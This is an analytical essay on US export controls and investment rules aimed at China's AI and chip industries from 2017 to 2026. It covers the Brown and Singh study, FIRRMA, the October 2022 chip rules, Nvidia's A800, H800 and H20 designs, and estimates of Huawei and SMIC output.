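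Some of the excitement about AI in China was ordinary commercial fashion, similar to that in Silicon Valley in the summer of 2017. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described chatbot start-ups filling investors' schedules and mid-sized companies rushing to show off self-driving cars.

### Venture capital as a leak

The Pentagon had opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to buy technology from start-ups. Brown and Singh, who worked with the office, noticed how many of those start-ups had Chinese investors. Their paper *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018) reported that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. These investors put money into AI, robotics, self-driving vehicles and virtual reality, the same fields the Pentagon hoped would supply its third offset.

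The most original part of the study is its argument about timing. Government laboratories or government money had produced much of the technology behind the first two offsets, so the American military had it years before anyone else. Young companies with large consumer markets were developing the technology for the third, and they sold shares to whoever offered good terms. A Chinese investor could therefore learn about a new technology when the Pentagon did. On this argument, the United States might never gain the advantage, even if nobody stole anything.

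Brown and Singh then showed that neither of the government's main tools covered the problem. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, looked only at deals that gave a foreigner control, but venture investors usually buy minority stakes. Export controls covered finished products much better than early-stage research, and they needed allied cooperation to work. Brown and Singh discussed venture investment alongside espionage, cyber theft, academic exchange and recruitment. They conceded that some of these practices look commonplace individually, but argued that the combination revealed a deliberate effort "at a massive scale".

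Adding up cases in this way can reveal a real pattern that officials miss when they consider each one separately. It can also make innocent activity look sinister by association, and the study sometimes does this. Brown and Singh estimated that a quarter of graduate students in science and engineering in the United States were Chinese, and wrote that nearly all would take their skills home because they had no visas to stay. But National Science Foundation surveys showed that most Chinese students who earned doctorates were still in the United States years after graduating.

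The study circulated inside the government from early 2017 and became public in March 2018, according to MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018). MacroPolo, a research group that specialised in the Chinese economy, accepted that American law had gaps but found the evidence about investors thin. The headline figures count the full value of any funding round that a Chinese investor joined, so a Chinese fund's $2 million investment in a $50 million round adds $50 million to the total. Even counted this way, the sums peaked at $11.5 billion in 2015 and then fell by almost half.

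Brown and Singh also misdescribed one of their main examples, Hax, a firm that helps start-ups build hardware. They called it a Chinese venture firm involved in nearly half of the deals with Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016, but European entrepreneurs had founded it and a global investment firm backed it. They cited official awards as proof that the government sponsored another investor, Sinovation, but MacroPolo noted that Chinese agencies also gave such awards to water parks. MacroPolo's main objection was that Brown and Singh had concluded that Chinese funds were serving Beijing merely because Beijing wanted American technology and the funds bought shares in American start-ups. Some state-backed funds operated in Silicon Valley, but they were among the least active, reportedly because good start-ups would not take their money.

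The study was persuasive about the gaps in the law, which was enough for a legislator focused on military risk, but it was much less persuasive about what Chinese investors were doing.

### "Strategic competition"

The White House set out its general view in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), published that December. It named China and Russia as countries that "challenge American power, influence, and interests", and said past governments had assumed that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners: "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." This was a little unfair to those governments, which had never relied on engagement alone, but it stated the new policy clearly and ended engagement as the official default.

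A month later, the Department of Defense published the military version, its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018). The Pentagon wrote that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism," now mattered most to American security, and that the country's main challenge was the return of "long-term, strategic competition" by powers that wanted to revise the international order. It called China "a strategic competitor using predatory economics to intimidate its neighbors".

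The White House wrote that the American military was still the strongest in the world but that its advantages were shrinking. Elbridge Colby, who presented the defence strategy to reporters, said in GBH's *U.S. Military Advantage Over Russia and China Eroding, Pentagon Says* (2018), "The erosion of our military advantage is the problem." Neither the White House nor the Pentagon based their policy on a claim that China had caught up. The Pentagon expected China to seek dominance in its own region first, and later "displacement of the United States to achieve global preeminence". That description matches what Szayna and colleagues call a proto-peer. It also fits Brown and Singh's figures, which put American defence spending at about $600 billion in 2016 and China's at $215 billion. Brown and Singh called the competition "a long-term threat rather than a short-term crisis".

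"Strategic competition" was a useful phrase partly because it committed its users to little. Officials could use it for anything from tariffs to submarines. The White House added that competition "does not always mean hostility", and the Pentagon said its most far-reaching aim was a military relationship with China based on transparency and non-aggression. But once the phrase became central to a defence strategy, it also covered commercial questions. The Pentagon warned that rivals would have access to the same commercial advances in AI and computing as American forces, which could erode American superiority. Its remedy included better protection for the "National Security Innovation Base", a term that covered private companies and universities as well as arms makers.

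The Biden administration kept the idea. Its first strategic guidance, in March 2021, called China the only competitor potentially able to combine economic, diplomatic, military and technological power in a sustained challenge to the international system. That is close to RAND's old definition of a peer, except that the guidance described China as only potentially capable of such a challenge.

### Military-civil fusion

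U.S. officials cited military-civil fusion to explain why rivalry with China was a reason not to sell American chips even to a civilian business such as a search engine. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and people between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Chinese leaders had tried versions of it for decades before Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017, the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to advance it.

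Hardly anyone disputes the argument's starting premise that AI chips and software have both civilian and military uses, and that civilian companies now make the best of them.

The next premise is that such technology in China reaches the PLA. *Strategic Innovation and Great Power Competition*, published in The Strategy Bridge, described a Chinese state that wanted to harness academic, industrial and military advances together, above all in dual-use fields. Chinese leaders announced this intention publicly, in speeches and in the 2017 AI plan.

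The argument also depends on the Chinese state being able to compel companies that would prefer to stay out of military work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private firms, and no company could expect an independent court to protect it from the security services. American companies have more freedom to refuse. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. The following year General Joseph Dunford, the top American military officer, complained to senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

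If these premises hold, the seller learns little from the buyer's identity or promises, and a civilian sale is in effect a military sale. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, concluded in 2019 that if China could get a technology and its officials saw a military use for it, one could be fairly sure they would use it that way.

Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the AI plan, became the best-known critic of this conclusion, though she took the PLA's ambitions very seriously. In January 2021 she and Lorand Laskai argued that Americans were treating fusion as already achieved when it was still an aspiration. Chinese leaders campaigned for fusion because their civilian and military sectors had long been poorly connected. State-owned arms conglomerates guarded their contracts, secrecy rules kept private firms out, and local officials relabelled ordinary industrial parks as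 fusion projects to attract money. Kania and Laskai also pointed out that Beijing had modelled much of the policy on the United States, where the Pentagon has worked with universities and commercial firms since the Second World War.

There are also objections to the premise that Chinese companies can be compelled to help the state. Having the legal power to demand help doesn't mean the government routinely uses it, and large Chinese technology companies have at times resisted handing customer data even to the central bank. But many Chinese firms sell to the PLA because it pays, so the argument may not need compulsion.

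Defenders of the argument replied that military-civil fusion was uneven but real, that the PLA needed only a few good companies to cooperate, and that Beijing was working to remove the obstacles Kania listed. The FDD (2023), a Washington think tank, went further, telling Congress that treating the competition as a straightforward innovation race was often self-defeating because Beijing used military-civil fusion as a strategy "for power projection". The comparison with the United States shows that the policy is normal, but a normal policy can still be dangerous in a hostile country.

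Both sides can be right about the facts, because the conclusion can be read in two ways. The stronger claim, that every civilian sale is a military sale, is false if fusion works as unevenly as Kania found. The weaker claim, that a seller can never be sure a civilian sale will stay civilian, is very hard to refute, but it is also true of many goods that nobody proposes to ban, such as lorries.

The effect of refusing a sale then depends on how many chips the military needs. Suppose that, of the 10,000 chips in the imaginary order, the PLA wants 300 for targeting software. Refusing the order costs the supplier $300 million in sales, and the PLA can probably still get 300 chips from smugglers, older stock or Chinese manufacturers. If the PLA wants 8,000, a refusal hurts it because it will struggle to replace them. Military-civil fusion is therefore a much stronger reason for controlling computing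 in bulk than for controlling small numbers of chips. Between 2017 and 2021, few people on either side had good evidence of how many chips the PLA needed; researchers later began to look for it in the PLA's purchasing records.

### The laws of August 2018

Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in November 2017 to widen CFIUS reviews and cited Brown and Singh's study as an inspiration, according to MacroPolo. The House passed its version by 400 votes to 2. Congress included the final text in the annual defence act, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a government account from the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, also links the study to the law. Brown co-wrote the study as a fellow in that programme.

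This part of the act, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), closed the gap that Brown and Singh had described. CFIUS could now review a foreign minority investment in a company with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor would get a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in decisions about the technology. Foreigners could still make purely passive investments. The law applies to investors from every country, but Congress required regular reports only on investments from China.

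Cornyn had also wanted CFIUS to review American companies' joint ventures abroad, through which firms often shared technology with Chinese partners. IBM and other large companies lobbied against this. Congress instead dealt with the issue in the Export Control Reform Act, a companion law in the same defence act.

The old statute controlling dual-use exports expired in 2001, and presidents had since used emergency powers to keep its rules in force. The new act gave permanent legal authority to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Congress also declared that national security required the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. By that standard, a foreign company's commercial success can be a security problem even if its country's military never uses the product. The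 Defense Science Board had reasoned similarly about Japanese memory chips in 1987, but it had proposed a research institute, while Congress now planned to use export licensing.

The act also told officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to require licences for sending them to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Officials had to weigh whether foreigners could get the technology elsewhere and whether controls would harm research at home. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of 14 fields. The list included AI, with subheadings as broad as computer vision and speech recognition.

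This led to very few controls on AI software. Companies and universities objected that the categories covered much of modern computing. A more basic problem was that AI researchers publish their methods and often their code, and American export rules generally do not apply to published information. In January 2020 BIS imposed a narrow control on software that helps automate the analysis of satellite images. Chips and the machines that make them were a more practical target for officials because they are physical goods from a few suppliers.

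In April 2020 the Commerce Department used the fusion argument to end an exemption that had let American firms send certain sensitive goods to civilian buyers in China without a licence. It said that countries such as China were integrating civilian and military technology so closely that sellers could no longer tell which use a product would serve. In May, Trump applied the same reasoning to people when he barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported military-civil fusion.

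Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, found that Chinese analysts saw the investment limits, the export laws and the measures against the telecommunications company Huawei as containment, meant to slow China's rise as a scientific power.

### Was it an arms race?

By then many people were calling the contest a race. Brown and Singh cited a New York Times article from February 2017 with "Artificial Intelligence Arms Race" in its headline. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and newspapers quoted him for years. In *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) used a milder phrase, promising advice on how to win the "technology race" with China.

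Several specialists objected to calling the contest an arms race. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Such inventions change the balance of power, sometimes profoundly, but their spread is not usually called an arms race. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding added an economic objection the same year. In an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss, but both countries can benefit from advances in AI. American and Chinese researchers read each other's papers, train in each other's laboratories and often work for the same companies, and a medical program invented in Shanghai can also help patients in Chicago.

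Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. In 2019, Heather Roff objected that the phrase "AI arms race" treats many techniques as one kind of weapon, and that leaders who accept it may make policies for a contest that does not exist.

The usual reply is the narrower claim that two militaries can compete to put AI into weapons, even if AI as a whole is not a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole but accept that this competition could include an arms race in military applications.

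In 2021, Paul Scharre questioned even the narrow version of the arms-race claim. Scholars normally use "arms race" to mean that rivals are driving up each other's military spending or forces at an unusual rate. Scharre saw no such surge, and AI took only a small part of defence budgets. But he did see two dangers that can arise even when spending is modest: militaries might rush untested systems into service for fear of falling behind, and machines reacting to machines could leave commanders too little time to stop a crisis.

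Scharre's test seems right. An arms race requires a build-up, and each side must be responding to the other. The planning documents of 2017 and 2018 show plenty of mutual response, but the evidence for a build-up in military AI was weak when he wrote. His assessment does not cover later years.

The objections had little effect on how people talked. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, observed in *US-China AI Race* that race rhetoric had grown from a "sporadic talking point" into an institutional position, which industry used to resist antitrust and privacy rules. *Analysing the US-China AI Cold War Narrative*, a 2024 Manchester working paper, urged scholars to examine the emotional power of such stories and to include the views of third countries. Povolny (2025) reported in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that the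 technology chief of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, was still telling investors in February 2025, "We are in an AI arms race".

### The National Security Commission on AI

The defence act of August 2018 also created a commission to advise Congress and the president on AI and national security. The idea came from Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican. She introduced a bill for it two months after chairing the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *China’s Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019).

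Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the 15 commissioners. His deputy was Robert Work, who had put AI at the centre of the Third Offset Strategy. Other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. The members understood the technology far better than most of Congress. Their companies also stood to gain if the government bought more AI and saw less reason to restrain the firms that made it. The commission met largely in private until 2020, when a federal judge ruled in a privacy group's lawsuit that it had to open its meetings.

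The commissioners published their final report, more than 700 pages long, in March 2021. They judged that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and could overtake the United States as the world leader within ten years if nothing changed. They used "peer" in a much narrower sense than RAND had. A country can match American research on image recognition and still be unable to sustain a global war, but readers of a report on national security could easily confuse the two meanings.

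They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They proposed easier immigration for skilled researchers, which conflicted with the recent suspicion of Chinese students. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons because they thought Russia and China would probably not honour it. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

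Some critics objected to the whole outlook. An essay from the AI Now Institute accepted that Chinese surveillance and repression were urgent concerns but accused the commission of treating a conflict of civilisations as "both inevitable and just". It traced the fear behind this view to old racist images of Asia.

On chips, the commissioners advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology and usually takes two to three years, so this meant a lead of roughly five years. In early 2021 TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, while China's best manufacturer, SMIC, was at 14 nanometres, a gap of about three generations by the industry's usual count. The leading factories were in Taiwan, however, and Intel's were behind them. Work warned that the United States was only 110 miles, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait,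 from losing its lead and perhaps falling two generations behind.

The commissioners recommended keeping that lead by both speeding up American progress and slowing China's. In January 2017, Obama's science advisers had relied mostly on speeding up American progress. Four years later, the commission proposed large tax credits for American chip factories and urged Washington to agree with the Netherlands and Japan to normally refuse China the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. These included the newer models of the 193-nanometre machines, which Chinese factories were already using.

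## 2019 to 2024: limiting China's computing power

Older export controls protected specific technologies, such as a radar design or a satellite part. Between 2019 and 2022, American officials went from restricting a single company to trying to limit China's most advanced computing power, whoever in China owned the computers.

### Huawei and SMIC

By 2019 Huawei, which also makes phones, was the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment. American officials feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks. In January 2019 prosecutors charged Huawei with deceiving banks about its business in Iran, and in May the Commerce Department used these narrower allegations as its formal grounds for putting the company on the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods without a licence.

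The listing damaged Huawei's phone sales outside China, because new models lost Google's apps, but it had little effect on the company's chip supply. Huawei designed its own processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. American rules generally covered a foreign product only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of its value, and a Taiwanese chip contained very little.

The Commerce Department therefore based its next controls on the equipment used to make a chip rather than on the chip's contents. The foreign direct product rule extends U.S. export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In May 2020 the department adapted the rule to Huawei, requiring factories anywhere in the world to get an American licence to make Huawei-designed chips if they used American machines or software, as every advanced factory did. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other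 companies until August, when the department changed the rule again to block those purchases too.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent the following year, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand. Phones with Huawei's own Kirin processors did not return to the market until August 2023, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the new processor. The cut-off had given Huawei, one of China's most capable companies, a strong reason to help build a domestic supply chain.

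The Commerce Department had already added SMIC itself to the Entity List in December 2020, citing links to China's arms industry, which SMIC denied. Officials said they would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres or below, and would consider other requests case by case. But many machines can make both older and newer chips, so the rule blocked less equipment than it seemed to. SMIC could not get an extreme ultraviolet machine, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had never let ASML ship one to China. It used older machines instead and started shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2022, four years after TSMC, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*.

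### "As large of a lead as possible"

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI advised staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped that kind of target in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He argued that advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

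If the United States aims to stay two generations ahead, American suppliers can sell China slightly better machines each time the leading factories move forward, and both countries advance. If it aims for the largest possible lead, every Chinese advance counts as a loss. The policy then has no end point, and Chinese leaders cannot identify any level of progress that Washington would accept.

Sullivan also cited the war in Ukraine as evidence that export controls could be more than a preventive tool. He claimed that Western controls had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips into military equipment, which showed that they could harm adversaries and "over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". The precedent is awkward because the controls on Russia were a response to its invasion of a neighbour, while controls on China would be a precaution. Russia also kept firing missiles containing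 Western chips, which it bought through intermediaries.

Sullivan's hosts were the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. When SCSP released its first report, its board adviser Nadia Schadlow, who had been the main author of Trump's 2017 security strategy, called China America's "most capable technology peer, and most threatening military rival". She was careful to call China a peer in technology without claiming that its forces were equal to America's.

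The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reported that in 2022 Sullivan ran an exercise from the White House Situation Room on a possible AI arms race with China. Officials considered trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The results are classified. Sullivan later acknowledged that nobody had planned for the United States loosening its own controls.

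### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the most important export rule of the period, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered chips, chipmaking tools, people and supercomputers. Senior officials hailed it as a paradigm shift, according to *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

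Anyone sending a top AI chip, or a computer containing one, to China now needed a licence, and officials would refuse most applications. A new version of the foreign direct product rule covered chips made in Taiwan or elsewhere with American technology. BIS had used this method against Huawei in 2020 and now applied it to all of China.

BIS added certain chipmaking machines to its control list. It also required a licence for any American item, however minor, if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, flash memory with 128 layers or more, and DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. Chinese companies had already reached or nearly reached all three thresholds, so BIS was trying to stop China from expanding its existing production as well as from making more advanced chips.

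The controls on people went further still, requiring Americans, including permanent residents, to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make such chips, even if they supplied nothing American and could not tell what the chips were for. Within days, American toolmakers were withdrawing engineers from Chinese plants, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion double-precision operations a second, or 200 quadrillion at single precision, in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, performs up to 19.5 trillion double-precision operations a second, so about 5,100 of them reach the threshold. BIS required a licence for many goods bound for such a system. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations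 already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, and companies that sell facial recognition software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. Its most specific evidence was that the National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers with American chips. BIS believed China used both in work on nuclear explosives. It also based its case on military-civil fusion. Existing controls on Americans generally applied only if they knew what the goods were for, so BIS removed that condition for advanced chips.

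BIS wrote that "the ability to produce indigenously within China these types of advanced ICs", or integrated circuits, would be contrary to American interests. This clearly shows the change in aim from older controls, which were meant to protect American knowledge from theft. Under BIS's reasoning, a chip that Chinese engineers invented and made themselves would also be a threat.

### How the chip limits worked

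BIS gave each chip a score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second factor is there because a chip can usually do twice as many operations if the numbers are half as long. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 was just over the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 control applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This requirement was meant to separate processors built for large training clusters from those that work alone.

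Nvidia responded by making the A800, a version of the A100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It also slowed the links on the H100 to make the H800. Both chips performed AI calculations as fast as the originals, and Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, bought large numbers of them.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations a second | Score | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
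|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | No licence | No licence |

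In October 2023 BIS abolished the link test and kept the limit of 4,800, which was enough to cover the A800 and H800. A designer could still split one large processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and rejoin them in China. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more. An A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would still need a licence.

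Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368, divided by its area of 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9. BIS had also created a lower band of chips that sellers had to report before exporting. This band covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 or, for weaker chips, a density of at least 3.2. The H20 was just under both thresholds.

The H20 does arithmetic at only 15 percent of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it reads memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, and that helps when a finished model answers questions, because the chip must read through the model's parameters to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each requires reading 70 gigabytes per token, so for a single user an H100 can produce at most 48 tokens a second and an H20 at most 57. The H20's advantage shrinks when a server handles many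 users together, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for several answers at once, so it has more arithmetic to do per read.

In 2022, BIS based its limits on what mattered most for training and did not count memory speed. The H20 became more valuable as companies spent more of their computing on running models, and its sale to China became a major dispute in 2025. Engineers can also use any numerical limit as an exact design target. They adapted to each rule within months, and officials then took about a year to respond to the new designs.

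### Memory, machines and the rest of the world

American toolmakers lead in several steps of chip production, but the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS imposed the 2022 rule alone, and in January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to add their own restrictions, which took effect in Japan that July and in the Netherlands that September. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML is not allowed to sell China any machine that aligns successive layers more accurately than 1.5 nanometres, while its best machines now align them to within less than 1 nanometre. Chinese factories bought heavily while they could, and in 2024 they accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales.

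On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its export controls on China to high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea, and to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of several metals to the United States.

The memory control targeted a real weakness, because Huawei's AI chips depended on Korean memory, but reports of it had circulated for months, and the time this gave Chinese firms to stockpile made it much less effective. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that before the control took effect, Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei had also used another company to obtain processors from TSMC, which did not know it was making them for Huawei.

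By then BIS was also worried that chips could reach China through third countries. In 2023 it had extended the licence requirement to more than 40 of them. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered the whole world.

The diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, could buy chips totaling 790 million points on the same scoring system until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 points each. Large American cloud companies could apply for permission to build beyond that limit. BIS also planned to control exports of the parameters of unpublished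 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1.

The rule followed from the reasoning in Sullivan's speech. If the United States should have as large a lead in computing as possible, Washington has to know where all the large computers are. But the rule also signalled to friendly governments that the United States did not quite trust them, and Nvidia argued that it would push them towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, though the limits on sales to China itself remained.

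### Does the case for the controls hold?

The official argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI could decide a war.
- Computing power limits who can build it.
- The United States and its allies hold the choke points.
- China cannot replace them soon.

In the 2022 rule, BIS claimed only that AI was improving China's military decisions and weapons, not that it could decide a war. Sceptics point out that most weapons need little computing. Missiles use chips designed decades ago, and China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 with computers far weaker than a modern phone. Small orders, like the 300 chips for targeting software, are also hard to stop. Supporters answer that China stopped nuclear testing in 1996, so designing a new warhead there relies on simulation, which does need supercomputers. They add that nobody yet knows what very large models will do for espionage, hacking or planning, and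 that if a government waits for proof, China will already have the hardware. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about selling chips in bulk, but a weaker reason to seek the largest possible lead, because China's reaction is also uncertain.

The link between computing power and AI is firmer, but it changes over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a country with fewer chips may still reach the same capability later. DeepSeek became the most common example. The usual reply is that a developer with more chips can use the same techniques and stay ahead, and that running a model for millions of people takes a lot of hardware even if the model was cheap to train. Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different dangers. Controls delay China in reaching a fixed level of capability, such as a program that can break into power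 stations. They could also help keep China from being ahead when a war begins, for as long as they last.

Several countries control the choke points, and their interests differ. Dutch and Korean companies lose Chinese customers under these rules, and their governments never adopted the U.S. aim of the largest possible lead. Washington can compel some cooperation through the foreign direct product rule, but each use gives foreign firms a reason to design products without American parts, as European satellite makers did after 1998. Supporters of the rules reply that nobody has yet built an advanced chip factory without American tools, and that the Dutch and Japanese did join in 2023. Congress may soon strain that cooperation. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian trade report, describes a bill that would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies or servicing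 the ones they have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026.

Critics also argue that the controls speed up the shift away from American chips that they are supposed to prevent. Before 2022, Chinese internet firms preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, so Huawei had few demanding customers and little chance to improve. *GT Voice*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credits years of tightening controls with speeding up the development of an industry that relies far less on American chips. The newspaper has an interest in saying that U.S. policy has failed, but the mechanism is plausible, and it resembles how the 1986 agreement with Japan helped South Korean memory makers. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already backing a domestic chip industry by 2015, long before the controls, and would have pursued one anyway. China's actual chip output is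 the best evidence for judging both claims.

### Chinese hardware in 2026

SMIC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, and its profit more than doubled in a year, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Most of what it makes is still fairly old technology, and estimates of its advanced output differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers at these levels, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026. The figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity and Nikkei reported actual output.

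Even the higher figure, 60,000 wafers a month, is only about an eighth of SMIC's total capacity. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) puts that total at 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Advanced chips use larger wafers, and 60,000 of those equal 135,000 eight-inch wafers.

SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. TSMC has since begun production at 2 nanometres. By the usual count, SMIC is two or three generations behind, about the same as in early 2021. The gap that the National Security Commission on AI wanted remains, but it has not clearly grown, though Sullivan wanted it to.

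The difference in AI chips is much larger, because Huawei trails in both the quality and number of its chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations a second, per chip | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
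| Memory bandwidth, per chip | 4 TB/s (Ascend 950DT) | 8 TB/s (B300) |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. This estimate is model-based, but even Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei reaches only 6 percent. Huawei's chips compare better for running models than for training them. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets the same memory bandwidth per dollar from both.

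Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, which suggests that the December 2024 control is working, though it came late. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind, and most of the rest use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is growing fast. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, though a worldwide shortage had also raised prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

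Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by selling "super-nodes", which link hundreds or thousands of processors so closely that they can work as one machine. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reported in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of an earlier model. At 384 chips each, that would be nearly 400,000 processors. Huawei also said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI considers these large systems Huawei's strongest area but notes that the company does not publish the figures needed to judge them. Huawei's software is also much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

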